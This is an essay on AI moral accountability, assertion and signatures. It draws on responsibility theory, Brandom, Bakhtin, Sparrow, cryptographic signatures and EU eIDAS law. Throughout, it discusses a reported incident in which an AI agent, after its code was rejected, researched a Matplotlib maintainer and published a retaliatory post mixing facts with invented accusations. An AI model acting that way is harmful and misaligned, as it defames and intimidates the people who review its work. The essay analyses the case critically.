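# Whether AI systems can be morally accountable and sign for their outputs

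## What it means to be accountable for something

Being accountable for something one has done means having to answer to others for it. They may ask for an explanation, judge it, and impose a penalty if it falls short. People who sign a medical report or an engineering drawing become accountable for it in this way. AI systems now draft such documents, and AI agents (systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no approval of each step) also publish text and submit code under their own names. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a machine could be accountable for what it produces, and who would have to answer for it if the machine could not.

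A dispute over a small code change in February 2026 raised most of these questions. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires any new code to have a human behind it who can show that they understand the change. An AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted code meant to make the library slightly faster, and Shambaugh closed the request. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then searched his past contributions and personal information and published a blog post that mixed facts with invented details and accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. The AI Incident Database entry *SOUL.md* dates the incident to 11 February. In a follow-up post, *More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh added that he had also closed the request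 because he had set the task aside as an exercise for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to make the fix himself.

At first nobody came forward to answer for the attack. Shambaugh held that whoever deployed an agent is in theory responsible for it, but this one ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, and he could not find out whose computer it was on. The operator wrote to him some days later, but anonymously. Shambaugh quotes the message in his fourth post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026), which survives as a copy in the AI Incident Database. The operator called the project a "social experiment", denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They did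 not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

How far the agent acted alone remains uncertain. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that it wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an AI. He argued for autonomy on the grounds that the agent was active for 59 hours without a break and that the research and writing were too fast for a person to have done by hand. These estimates come from the injured party, and outsiders cannot check the operator's account because the agent's public activity is the only record of what it did.

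Even a full record would establish only who or what caused the post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causing an outcome from being morally responsible for it, which means being someone who can properly be praised or blamed for it. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused it but may deserve no blame, and the same is true of a young child who causes harm. In the Matplotlib case, the causes include the agent's software, the models that generated its text, and an operator who started it and then stopped watching. Deciding which of these, if any, is to blame takes a further argument. Legal liability, a duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, is different again, because the law can impose it on people who did nothing morally wrong.

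### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Philosophers also divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability, a distinction that goes back largely to an exchange between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson in the 1990s. In Watson's sense, an act is attributable to a person when it comes from her values and so reveals something about what she cares about. Accountability also involves other people, who demand certain conduct of her and respond adversely when she fails to comply. Because this kind of blame can hurt, Watson thinks it raises questions of fairness that attribution alone does not. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, gives the example of someone whose moral faculties have been blunted by long psychological trauma and who commits a crime with ill intent. The crime is attributable to them, but it may be unfair to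 blame them for it in full.

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability as a third conception. A person is answerable if others can properly ask for the reasons on which they acted, and they can give them. His examples, which Smith (2012) retells and disputes in a reply with the same title, can be adapted to a single marriage. Every year Martha hints at the anniversary present she would like, and every year George misses the hints and brings carnations, the flowers she likes least. She is disappointed in him but does not resent him or want to punish him. George is answerable here because Martha can learn from his reasons, or his lack of them, how much her tastes matter to him. In another version, she finds proof of several affairs and swings a golf club at him. She is now holding him to account for violating a basic demand of the marriage.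 Shoemaker illustrates attributability alone with other people, including an ex-wife who cannot stop caring about a man who treated her horribly. If Martha were that ex-wife, her attachment would belong to who she is, but on Shoemaker's view it would not rest on reasons, so there would be no point in asking her to justify it.

Smith thinks that each of the three cases involves either answerability or no responsibility at all. She argues that the ex-wife's attachment probably rests on reasons, because people asked about such feelings can point to a shared history, though she admits that examples will not settle this. Her argument about George is more convincing. If Martha had finally lost her temper over the carnations, nothing about George or his act would have changed, so it would be odd if he had acquired a new kind of responsibility. Only the seriousness of his failure and her response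 to it vary. Smith also points out that if we call someone a coward for staying indoors, we take the word back once we learn that the person has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, even though the condition explains much of what the person does.

This is a reason not to sort kinds of responsibility by how other people happen to react. It is a weaker objection to Watson, who argued that facts about the wrongdoer, such as a ruinous upbringing, can make a sanction unfair without making the act any less theirs. (Smith would treat those facts as part of the ethics of blaming.) The disagreement has practical consequences for machines. The file that set MJ Rathbun's personality contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Call things out", and the attack on Shambaugh fit that personality closely. If Shoemaker is right, someone might attribute the post to the agent's character without supposing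 that the agent could answer for anything. If Smith is right, an agent that cannot answer for its reasons bears no moral responsibility of any kind, so calling the post "spiteful" describes only how it is written.

### Who answers, to whom, and for what

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability in institutions as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In Lechterman's definition, someone accounts to someone else for some state of affairs according to some norm, which makes the standard of judgement explicit. A claim that someone is accountable therefore has to specify who answers, to whom, for what, by which standard, and with what consequences.

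A side episode of the Matplotlib affair has all five. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story and printed quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. He publicly asked the site for a correction and an explanation. It took the article down and admitted in a brief statement that AI had fabricated the quotes. The publisher answered to Shambaugh and to its readers for breaking the rule that a quotation reproduces what somebody said, and it was publicly embarrassed. Shambaugh had far fewer means of holding MJ Rathbun accountable. The agent posted an apology, which has at least the form of an answer, but kept submitting code to other projects. Its account became inactive only around the time that he asked the anonymous operator to shut it down.

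An actor can be accountable to some parties and not to others. Lechterman uses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between forensic accountability, which anyone can owe for a wrong under general moral or legal standards, and agent accountability, which someone owes to the party that delegated a task to them. ("Agent" here has its older meaning of a person who acts on another's behalf.) A noisy neighbour has forensic accountability, while an employee has agent accountability to an employer. The World Bank, in an example Lechterman borrows, is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. MJ Rathbun was in a similar position on a tiny scale. It kept a blog so that its operator could follow its work, which was a sort of account to the person who had delegated it. Shambaugh had delegated nothing to it, so his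 complaint was forensic.

Some writers on AI use the term in an even weaker sense. According to Lechterman, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that present and near-term systems cannot be responsible for wrongdoing, because they lack the relevant intentional states, but can be accountable for it, because people can modify or delete them. This sense does not require a machine to understand anything or to explain itself, although the obligation to explain comes first in Bovens's definition. Because deleting a program is much easier than getting it to justify itself, readers should check which of the two senses a writer intends when calling an AI system "accountable".

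### Control, knowledge and moral agency

Philosophers have traditionally held that moral responsibility requires control over an act and some knowledge of what one is doing. On one standard account, having control means that one could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged that account in 1969 with a thought experiment. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones shows signs of deciding against it. Jones decides on the action by himself, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own. Critics reply that if Black can predict Jones's decision with certainty, the story assumes determinism, which is the point in dispute, and that if Black cannot, Jones may have had an alternative after all. The story still shifted much of the debate from alternatives to whether people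 act on reasons of their own. This matters for machines because a philosopher who thinks humans could be responsible in a deterministic world cannot dismiss a computer merely because its program fixes what it does.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes the knowledge condition as concerning a "cognitive" or "intellectual" property that an agent must have to be responsible for something. The person at the switch is excused because they did not meet this condition. The operator of MJ Rathbun offered a similar excuse, that they had not read the post. But they could have stopped the AI agent at any time, and they had told it not to ask them, so they were partly to blame for their own ignorance. The AI agent had gathered plenty of information about Shambaugh, but people dispute whether a program that handles information knows or controls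 anything in the sense that blame requires.

Many philosophers add that a responsible agent must be able to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to torture people as his father did. He does what he wants and approves of his desires, but his upbringing has left him unable to see that torture is wrong, and Wolf doubts that it is fair to hold him responsible. Others would still blame him, arguing that the cruelty is his own.

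A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be responsible for it, while a moral patient can be wronged. Normal adults are both, but infants and most animals are only patients. One can wrong a dog, for example, but the dog does no wrong when it bites. One commenter under Shambaugh's first post confused the two ideas, describing MJ Rathbun as "a conscious mind having feelings" and its apology as "taking responsibility". Feelings would bear on whether people can wrong MJ Rathbun, but, as with the dog, they would not show that it can answer for what it wrote.

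### What "the AI" refers to

"The AI" that attacked Shambaugh could mean any of four things. It could be the model, which is the trained network that generates the text; an instance, which is a running copy of a model with its own context and memory; the deployed product, here OpenClaw; or a company that trained a model or sells access to it. In ordinary chatbot use, the four usually correspond closely enough that nobody notices the difference, but with MJ Rathbun they did not. The operator told Shambaugh that they had switched between models from several providers, so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing. Each session began with a blank memory, and only a set of text files carried over, including the personality file, which the agent could edit. The operator could not say when the line "Don't stand down" had been added to the personality file.

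A penalty would have to apply to the files, the models or the companies. Deleting the files would have ended MJ Rathbun without changing any of the models. Withdrawing a model would have inconvenienced all its other users, but perhaps not MJ Rathbun, because the operator could have switched providers. A penalty on the companies would have punished organizations that did not run the agent.

People often quote the rule that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so "must never make a management decision" in arguments about AI. The rule comes from a sheet attributed to an internal IBM training course of 1979. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017, whose author said it came from 1979 training material. The sheet had been found among the work papers of someone's father and was destroyed by a flood in 2019. An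 IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, but this proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The sheet may well be genuine, but the only evidence for its date and source is one person's word.

The argument behind the rule also needs the unstated premise that only someone who can answer for a management decision may make it. A manager might reject that premise and let the computer decide while remaining answerable for the result, as people already are for what their subordinates and pets do. So the rule leaves open whether a machine can answer for what it does, whether it can sign for its work in the sense that a signature commits the signer, and who answers in its place if it can do neither.

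## What signing a piece of work does

Signing a document can do up to four things at once. It links a particular person to the document. It can help show that nobody has altered the text since it was signed. It commits the signer to the content, such as a promise to pay or a claim that a bridge will carry forty tonnes. And it exposes the signer to consequences, because other people know whom to question, sue or dismiss if the content is wrong. These functions (identification, integrity, commitment and exposure) usually come together on paper, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of all. But a paper signature does not perform them all equally well. A signature at the foot of the last page does not show whether somebody has replaced page two, so parties to a contract often initial every page.

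A forged signature can look exactly like a real one, but it doesn't commit the person it names to anything. If a forger signs a doctor's name to a prescription, the doctor is a victim, and the forger faces punishment for deceiving people rather than for bad medical judgement.

A signature made by an autopen, a machine that holds a pen and reproduces someone's signature, can still commit that person. In 2005 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that a president may sign a bill by directing a subordinate to affix his signature with such a device, but may not delegate the decision to sign. Barack Obama, who was in France at the time, had an autopen sign an extension of the Patriot Act in May 2011. The 2025 dispute over Joe Biden's autopen was also about who had made the decision to sign. Donald Trump alleged that aides had used the autopen without Biden's knowledge, and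 Biden replied that he had made the decisions himself.

Politicians also commit themselves to speeches that other people wrote. An essay from the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study centre in Alabama, gives an older example, a bishop whose secretary drafts his letters. The bishop is completely bound by a letter that took him almost no effort, while an anonymous pamphlet leaves readers nobody to hold to it, even if a scholar spent years writing it. The essay adds that the bishop must be able to read and judge the letter, or his signature is only a gamble. That is sound advice, but the law often binds people who ignore it. In the English case of *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, and the court held her to it when the machine failed. People who sign AI-written text they cannot assess may be bound in the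 same way.

A company seal identifies an organization. A company is a legal person, meaning that the law treats it as able to hold rights and duties, so the seal can commit it and expose it to a lawsuit. But somebody with the authority to do so has to press the seal or order it pressed. Wherever these cases involve a real commitment, at least one human being decided to make it, even if that person did not write the words, make the mark or take on the debt personally.

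### Bakhtin on obligation

In *Toward a Philosophy of the Act* (English edition 1993), an unfinished treatise written around 1920, the Russian philosopher and literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin treated a decision of this kind as the source of obligation. He wrote that he is obliged by his own signature beneath an obligation, not by the obligation's content.

Sandler (2015), in *A strange kind of Kantian*, explains the example. A document may state that a certain person undertakes to do something, and anyone can analyse the text to work out what that would involve. But the text does not oblige the person to do it. They have to commit themselves, for instance by signing. Bakhtin was criticising a habit of thought he called "theoretism", in which people take objective statements to be the whole of reality and so overlook the difference between describing a deed and doing it.

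Apressyan (2025), in *The Concept of Answerability in Mikhail Bakhtin’s Moral Philosophy*, objects that an obligation binds through its content, since without content there is nothing to fulfil. He also thinks Bakhtin was thinking in pure concepts when he put so much weight on the signature. Soviet society was already moving quickly towards an order that could force almost anyone to sign statements discrediting themselves.

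Sandler's reading deals with the coerced signature, because he takes a signature to stand for the actual deed of committing oneself, which nobody performs by signing in jest or under duress. Apressyan's point about content is correct, but Bakhtin can accept most of it. A signature on a blank sheet obliges the signer to do nothing in particular, and an unsigned contract may oblige nobody at all, so a written obligation needs both content and a signature. A greater difficulty is that the deed Sandler describes is subjective and hidden, while people who rely on a signature need something they can see. If only that deed mattered, the café owner could have escaped by explaining that she had never inwardly accepted the small print.

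Bakhtin called his wider idea "non-alibi in Being". He thought that nobody has an alibi for their own life, because each person occupies a place that no one else can take and can do things from it that no one else can ever do. Sandler, in *Bakhtin and the Kierkegaardian Revolution*, describes theoretism as one modern way of seeking such an alibi, in which people dissolve the self that acts into objective content. Acting as a representative is another. According to Apressyan, Bakhtin worried that people who act only as representatives, in politics or in a religious rite, lose touch with their personal part in the deed, and he held that the duties of an office must remain part of the office-holder's own moral responsibility. On this view, the director who presses the company seal cannot say that only the company acted, and someone who signs a report drafted by an AI system cannot excuse its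 errors by saying that the machine wrote it.

The treatise is less clear about whom a person answers to. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires a forum, but Apressyan observes that Bakhtin does not at first say to whom anyone is responsible. Other people enter Bakhtin's account only gradually, as he moves toward the philosophy of dialogue in his later work.

### Assertion as a commitment

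*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) summarises the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting a claim is much like signing it. The speaker commits to the claim and, implicitly, to defending it with reasons if others challenge it. The commitment extends to whatever follows from the claim. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper ought also to accept that it conducts electricity and to deny that it is made of aluminium. A speaker who fails to do this makes a mistake, and listeners are entitled to point it out. Brandom calls this practice "deontic scorekeeping" because people keep track of what each speaker has committed to and is entitled to say.

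Actions count towards the score as well. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child is not about to grab a favourite toy and run, and has no idea that the sentence calls for anything of the kind. Brandom concludes that the child does not grasp what the words mean and so cannot really mean them. (An adult who hears them would be wise to check for smoke all the same.)

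A speaker's standing also depends on recognition. Someone may consider herself a good chess player, but whether she has that status depends on the judgement of the players she regards as good. In Sandler's reading of Bakhtin, other people cannot see the commitment, whereas Brandom holds that a person can acquire one only in a community that keeps track of people's commitments.

### The testimony gap

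Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, use Brandom's account to argue about machines. "Testimony" in their argument means telling people that something is so, in court or out of it. The core of the argument has two premises:

Premise 1: Asserting a claim is an act for which the speaker is responsible.

Premise 2: Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.

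Conclusion: Machines cannot assert claims, and so they cannot testify.

Premise 1 comes from Brandom and has some support in ordinary life. People praise and criticise each other for what they claim, stop consulting those who have judged badly, and punish professionals whose errors amount to malpractice. These practices would be hard to make sense of if asserting were not an action.

For premise 2, Sparrow and Flenady appeal to a near-consensus among writers on AI ethics. Sparrow's own explanation is that machines lack the expressive faces and bodies that give talk of remorse and punishment its sense, but the argument would work with any good reason for denying that machines are morally responsible. This makes the argument easier to accept, but it also makes it rely heavily on the consensus, which is slightly narrower than the premise requires. A passage they quote from Raul Hakli and Pekka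 Mäkelä concerns only "present-day" robots and AI agents, so someone could accept it and still think that a later machine might be responsible for what it does.

The two premises also seem to concern different kinds of responsibility. Brandom's speaker owes reasons, which is answerability. Sparrow's defence of premise 2 relies on remorse and punishment, which belong to accountability. If Shoemaker is right to separate answerability from accountability, perhaps a machine could give and defend reasons even though punishing it made no sense, and the conclusion would not follow. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that nobody really owes reasons unless others can impose some sanction for bad ones. That seems fair, but one sanction they mention is informal exclusion from later discussions, and people can easily exclude a machine. They would have to explain why exclusion is a sanction for a careless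 expert but not for a careless chatbot. Sparrow's explanation that a machine cannot suffer would supply the reason, but then the argument would depend on that explanation after all.

Sparrow and Flenady anticipate machines that can trace the links between concepts as well as people can. They reply that ChatGPT sometimes correctly reports that a red thing is coloured and is not green, but it cannot stop when a light turns red, or be responsible if it fails to stop. Stopping at the light is a poor test, because driverless cars do it. AI agents also act on text they have generated, as MJ Rathbun did when it submitted code and then published an attack, and a robot could be built to run from the burning house. The rest of the reply is the claim about responsibility, which repeats premise 2.

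In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) also starts from Brandom. He argues that undertaking a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker. He accepts that no test of what a system can do will show that it holds such a position, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines one. This conclusion is more consistent with Brandom's account. If standing depends partly on recognition, as it does for the chess player, facts about the machine alone cannot show that it will never have standing.

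But if present machines cannot testify, Sparrow and Flenady think that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for the machine and accepts responsibility for the quality of its output. They think people rarely notice this because somebody, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for the machine already. The person who vouches does not always need a complete explanation of how the machine works. It may be enough that they have watched it perform reliably over time and that their peers respect their judgement. But they remain responsible for the output. If someone disputes it, they owe that person a justification, and answering only that "the machine said so" is an excuse.

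The "testimony gap" opens when nobody is in a position to do this. An employer may hold a worker answerable for claims that the worker never agreed to stand behind and could not check. Sparrow and Flenady suggest that the testimony gap may be the same as the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody, human or machine, is properly responsible. A weapon system that lists targets only "tells" people things, but if soldiers routinely attack whatever is on the list, the moral problem is no smaller than if the machine had fired. Sparrow and Flenady doubt that any arrangement will close the gap for good, because a community that has agreed to rely on a machine could always discover that it was wrong to do so.

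### Evidence without a speaker

A thermometer reading of 39 degrees is a good reason to believe that a child has a fever, even though a thermometer asserts nothing. This is a difficulty for Sparrow and Flenady, who write that machine "assertions" in themselves give people no reason for belief or action. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) agrees with them that current language models cannot assert anything, but he allows that people may still gain knowledge from the models, perhaps as they do from a reliable clock. He borrows the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell people things, and indicators, which people can observe and draw conclusions from.

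Brandom concedes that indicators are evidence. He imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener may infer that a red thing is nearby, as they might from a photocell, because the squawks and the red things go together. The listener cannot use what the parrot "said" as a premise, since the parrot has not applied the concept of red or committed itself to accepting what follows from calling something red. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks. They accept that a person may watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track something, and form beliefs accordingly, but they insist that the person is responsible for doing so.

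This reply works only by narrowing their claim. Tree rings are evidence of past droughts, although nobody designed them or vouches for them, and a botanist working alone could learn to read them. She is responsible for her conclusions, but the rings are evidence because trees grow less in dry years. A machine's output can likewise give someone a reason to believe something, whether or not anybody has accepted responsibility for it. If Brandom is right, the machine cannot supply a claim that it stands ready to defend.

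How much a signature matters depends on the machine. An image classifier whose makers have measured its errors on thousands of scans can be relied on much as a thermometer is. A chatbot writes about almost anything, and its accuracy on French history is little guide to its accuracy on drug doses. Testers can sample its answers on a subject and estimate how often they are right, which gives readers some reason to believe the next one. But when a lot depends on a single surprising sentence, a reader will often want more than an average and will ask how the writer knows. A chatbot will answer, but somebody has to check that answer too, whereas a human witness has something to lose by answering carelessly.

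Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, argue for machine assertion using the example of an airport loudspeaker. They ask why an employee's announcement should count as an assertion if the same announcement from a computer does not, when it has the same function and passengers learn from it in the same way. Almotahari answers that human speakers normally pass on knowledge by taking their listeners' aims into account and trying to get things right for them. He calls this discursive respect and argues that listeners owe it in return. He reasons that nobody owes it to a language model, so language models do not have it. This argument will not help a reader who is unsure what language models are owed. A simpler answer to the airport case is that the assertion belongs to the organization and the computer delivers it, much as an autopen delivers a signature. Passengers who miss a flight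 because of a wrong announcement complain to the airport or the airline, whether the announcement came from a person or a computer.

### What a cryptographic signature proves

An AI agent can already sign its work in one well-defined sense, with a cryptographic signature, which is a number that software computes from a file and a secret key. The signer keeps this key private and publishes a second, mathematically related key. To sign a file, the software first reduces it to a hash, a short number that serves as the file's fingerprint, and then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, but in practice nobody can derive the private key from the public one.

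A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows the arithmetic behind a digital signature. Suppose an AI agent checks an engineering drawing and then writes a file containing the words BEAM OK.

1. **Hash.** The agent's software numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26 and adds them up: 2 + 5 + 1 + 13 + 15 + 11 = 47. It divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14.
2. **Sign with the private key.** The private key is 7. The software multiplies seven 14s together, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 20. The agent publishes the file with the signature 20.
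3. **Check with the public key.** The public key is 3, together with the number 33. A reader multiplies three 20s together to get 8,000, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 14. The reader then hashes the file, also gets 14, and accepts the signature.

If somebody changes the file to BEAM NO, the letters add up to 50 and the hash becomes 17, which does not match. The toy hash would miss a change from OK to KO, because the letters still add up to 47. Real hashes do not have this weakness. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits instead of 33, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and use those factors to calculate the private key.

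A digital signature provides integrity far better than ink does. It also provides identification, within limits. Checking the signature shows that whoever signed the file had the private key, but connecting that key to a name takes a certificate, a statement by a trusted organization that the key belongs to a certain person or company. If MJ Rathbun had signed everything it produced, Shambaugh could have confirmed that the code and the blog post were signed with the same key, but without a certificate he could not have discovered whose computer the agent was running on. The signatures also would not have settled how far the agent acted alone, because the operator could have signed their own words with the agent's key or replaced the model behind the agent while keeping the same key.

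A digital signature proves that some software processed a file with the key, but it does not by itself commit anyone to the file's contents. A signed figure of 20 for a beam passes the check even if the beam is about to collapse, and a server may sign thousands of log files a night that nobody reads. People do use the same mathematics to bind themselves to contracts, but the commitment comes from their decision to sign, under laws or agreements that give such signatures force. If an AI system cannot make that decision, a longer key will not turn its signature into a commitment.

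An AI system that signs with a cryptographic key is also not exposed to consequences for signing a false statement. Readers can stop trusting a key that has signed falsehoods, but its holder can generate a new one almost immediately. A platform could require a deposit for each key and confiscate the deposit after a false statement, but whoever put up the money would bear the loss.

### Electronic signatures and seals in EU law

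EU law distinguishes between a person who signs and an organization that marks its documents. The eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which governs electronic identification and related services, defines a signatory as a natural person (a human being) and an electronic signature as data that the signatory uses to sign. Companies and other legal persons cannot make electronic signatures in their own right. They make electronic seals, which can use the same underlying mathematics but are defined as data that ensure the origin and integrity of other data.

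Electronic signatures and seals have different legal effects. A "qualified" electronic signature, which requires a secure device and a certificate from a supervised provider that has verified the signer's identity, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and came from the organization named on the certificate. The regulation does not equate the seal with a handwritten signature, and whether a sealed document commits the company to its content depends on other law. Someone is still answerable for the identification, because providers are liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by failing in their duties.

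Under present EU law, an AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so it cannot be a signatory or the creator of a seal. It could still operate a company's seal. Companies already have software that seals invoices automatically in the company's name, and an AI agent could trigger the same process. The regulation is stricter about a person's own signature. For an "advanced" signature, the level below qualified, the signatory must be able, with a high level of confidence, to use the signing data under their sole control, while an advanced seal requires only that the organization have control. Someone who gave an AI agent their private key and let it sign whatever it chose would have difficulty claiming sole control.

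## The argument that accountability needs an expressive body

Sparrow and Flenady's own reason for denying that machines can be morally responsible is that machines have the wrong kind of body. Sparrow first argued for a version of this in *The Turing Triage Test* (2004) and has returned to it several times since. He does not number his steps, but they amount to the following:

Premise 1: A being can be morally responsible only if it is conceivable that it could feel remorse and be punished.

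Premise 2: This is conceivable only if people could, in principle, tell the being's real remorse or suffering from a mere appearance of it.

Premise 3: People can tell these apart only in beings with expressive faces, voices and bodies like those of living creatures.

Premise 4: Machines do not have faces, voices and bodies of this kind.

Conclusion: Machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do.

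Sparrow and Flenady describe their claims about remorse and punishment as "grammatical", a term they take from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Grammar in this sense covers the rules for using a concept, including when it makes sense to apply it. We know without examining any stones that none of them is a widower, because a stone is not the kind of thing that could marry. Sparrow thinks that calling a machine remorseful is a similar mistake to calling a stone a widower. The argument therefore does not rest on any experiment with machines, and an unrepentant murderer is no counterexample to premise 1, because people know what it would be for him to feel remorse and can say that he ought to.

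### Punishment and remorse

The condition about punishment comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper about autonomous weapons. He argues that holding someone responsible means treating them as a proper object of blame, and so of punishment. An army could dock an intelligent weapon's wages, lock it up, or give it shocks through the sensors that register damage. Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. If a victim's relative asked whether the machine had been punished enough, it would not be an adequate answer to say that its gears needed oil or that it could no longer play chess online. It must also be possible to punish the machine unjustly. People who learned that a machine they had punished was innocent would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it recompense.

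Sparrow (2012) argues in *Can machines be people* that if executing an innocent machine would not wrong it, no lighter punishment could either. He concludes that only a moral patient can be a moral agent.

The condition about remorse owes most to Raimond Gaita, an Australian philosopher who taught Sparrow. Gaita's *Good and Evil* puts remorse at the centre of moral life. A commentary on the book, *Evil* (2023), collects passages in which Gaita describes remorse as a pained and incredulous realisation of what one has done. A remorseful murderer is haunted by the particular person he killed, not just by the thought that he broke a rule. Remorse also differs from regret. The commentator, for example, does not regret the end of a first marriage, which seems to have been best for both people, but feels remorse for hurting the other person leading up to the divorce.

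According to Gaita, someone can haunt a wrongdoer in this way because of a certain kind of individuality. Sparrow uses the term to mean that a person has an inner life of their own, and he denies that machines can have one. Being distinguishable from others is not enough, since even two phones can be told apart by their serial numbers.

Sparrow tests the idea with a hospital that is running out of power. The doctor in charge must choose which of two patients to keep on life support. Later she must choose between the surviving patient and the hospital's diagnostic AI, which begs her to let it go on existing. The first choice could reasonably haunt her for years, whichever patient she chose. Sparrow proposes that machines will have the moral standing of persons when the second choice is the same kind of dilemma. He argues that this cannot happen while they have the character and appearance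 of machines.

### Standing behind one's words

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) applies Gaita's ideas to advice. In his example, Adam has to decide whether doctors should keep treating his comatose father, whose organs could save three other people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night. Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning, although he sees nothing wrong with using an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage. It doesn't matter who does the arithmetic for a mortgage, but the decision about the father is Adam's own, and any remorse he feels later will be about what he decided.

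Good moral advice also depends on who gives it. In Gaita's phrase, some people "stand behind" their words. They speak seriously, knowing that others may hold them responsible, and their lives give weight to what they say. The same sentence can be profound when such a person says it and banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow argues that machines have not led lives that could show they understand what is at stake, and that they lack the faces and voices people use to tell wisdom from glibness.

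This is a stricter requirement than Brandom's, under which a speaker stands behind a claim by being ready to defend it with reasons. A newly qualified engineer can defend and sign a beam calculation without having lived a life that gives the figures depth. Sparrow himself says that the value of engineering advice does not depend on its source. His point about moral authority is therefore a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a source of moral wisdom, but it does little to show that a machine could not be accountable for a drawing. To show that, he needs the claims about remorse and punishment.

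In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, an extended abstract replying to Sparrow, Gogoshin (2023) changes the story about Adam. An AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam cannot decide what to do, time is short, and no human knows him better than Hal does. Gogoshin thinks few people would criticise Adam for asking Hal what to do, provided he accepts that the decision is still his. Gogoshin adds that someone might take a message on a tea towel seriously without knowing who put it there.

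That is plausible, but in the new story Hal tells Adam what would best fit Adam's own values. Gogoshin admits that this does not make Hal an ethical expert. It also does not make Hal answerable for the advice, since Adam alone is responsible for the outcome in both versions.

### The filing cabinet

Premises 2 and 3 are about how people recognise remorse. A man who has done something terrible may be sorry, or he may only be annoyed about the consequences for himself. Sparrow and Flenady argue that people tell the difference from his face and tone of voice as he talks about it. If nobody could, even in principle, make such a judgement about some being, the distinction between remorse and annoyance would mean nothing when applied to that being.

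Sparrow's example is a machine that looks like a filing cabinet with many flashing lights on the front. The engineer who designed it explains that one pattern of lights means a small pain, another a great pain and a third happiness. People change how they treat the cabinet to spare it pain. Then the engineer returns and explains that she was reading from the wrong manual and the patterns mean something else. People must now wonder whether she has the right manual this time, whether the cabinet is displaying feelings it does not have, and whether it feels anything at all. Sparrow thinks no study of its behaviour or structure could settle this. Sparrow and Flenady return to the cabinet to ask what it would even mean to say it was "feeling remorse".

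People do not normally have this trouble with each other. In his *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein wrote that his attitude towards another person was "an attitude towards a soul", not an opinion that the person had one. He thought that people see pain in a face, rather than watching a body move and concluding that it probably contains a mind. The British philosopher Peter Winch, whom Sparrow follows, called this attitude a primitive reaction that comes before any belief about minds. For example, people wince when they see someone crack their head, and they look into a wounded person's face while binding the wound.

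People also react to machines. They describe laptops as sulking, and some say they grieve for broken robots. Sparrow compares such reports to those of observers who saw canals on Mars through weak telescopes. He doubts that most people who talk this way believe what they say, and suggests checking whether they would bury a robot and mark its grave, or turn to their friends for comfort after "killing" one. Some people might pass that test, and he would then ask whether their reaction was reasonable. This keeps the argument from depending on how many people sympathize with machines, but it also means that no amount of sympathy could count against it, so the argument has to be judged on its account of the concepts.

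### Paralysed faces and letters

People with Möbius syndrome are born with weak or paralysed facial muscles. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but can usually move only their eyes. People in both groups can still feel remorse.

Two points in Sparrow's papers could support an answer. He observes that people can doubt whether a particular person's feelings are genuine only because they are certain in ordinary cases. He also distinguishes a criminal whom nobody happens to be able to punish from a being whom nobody could even imagine punishing. Similarly, a paralysed woman is one of a kind of creature whose faces normally show their feelings, and others can imagine what her face would have shown.

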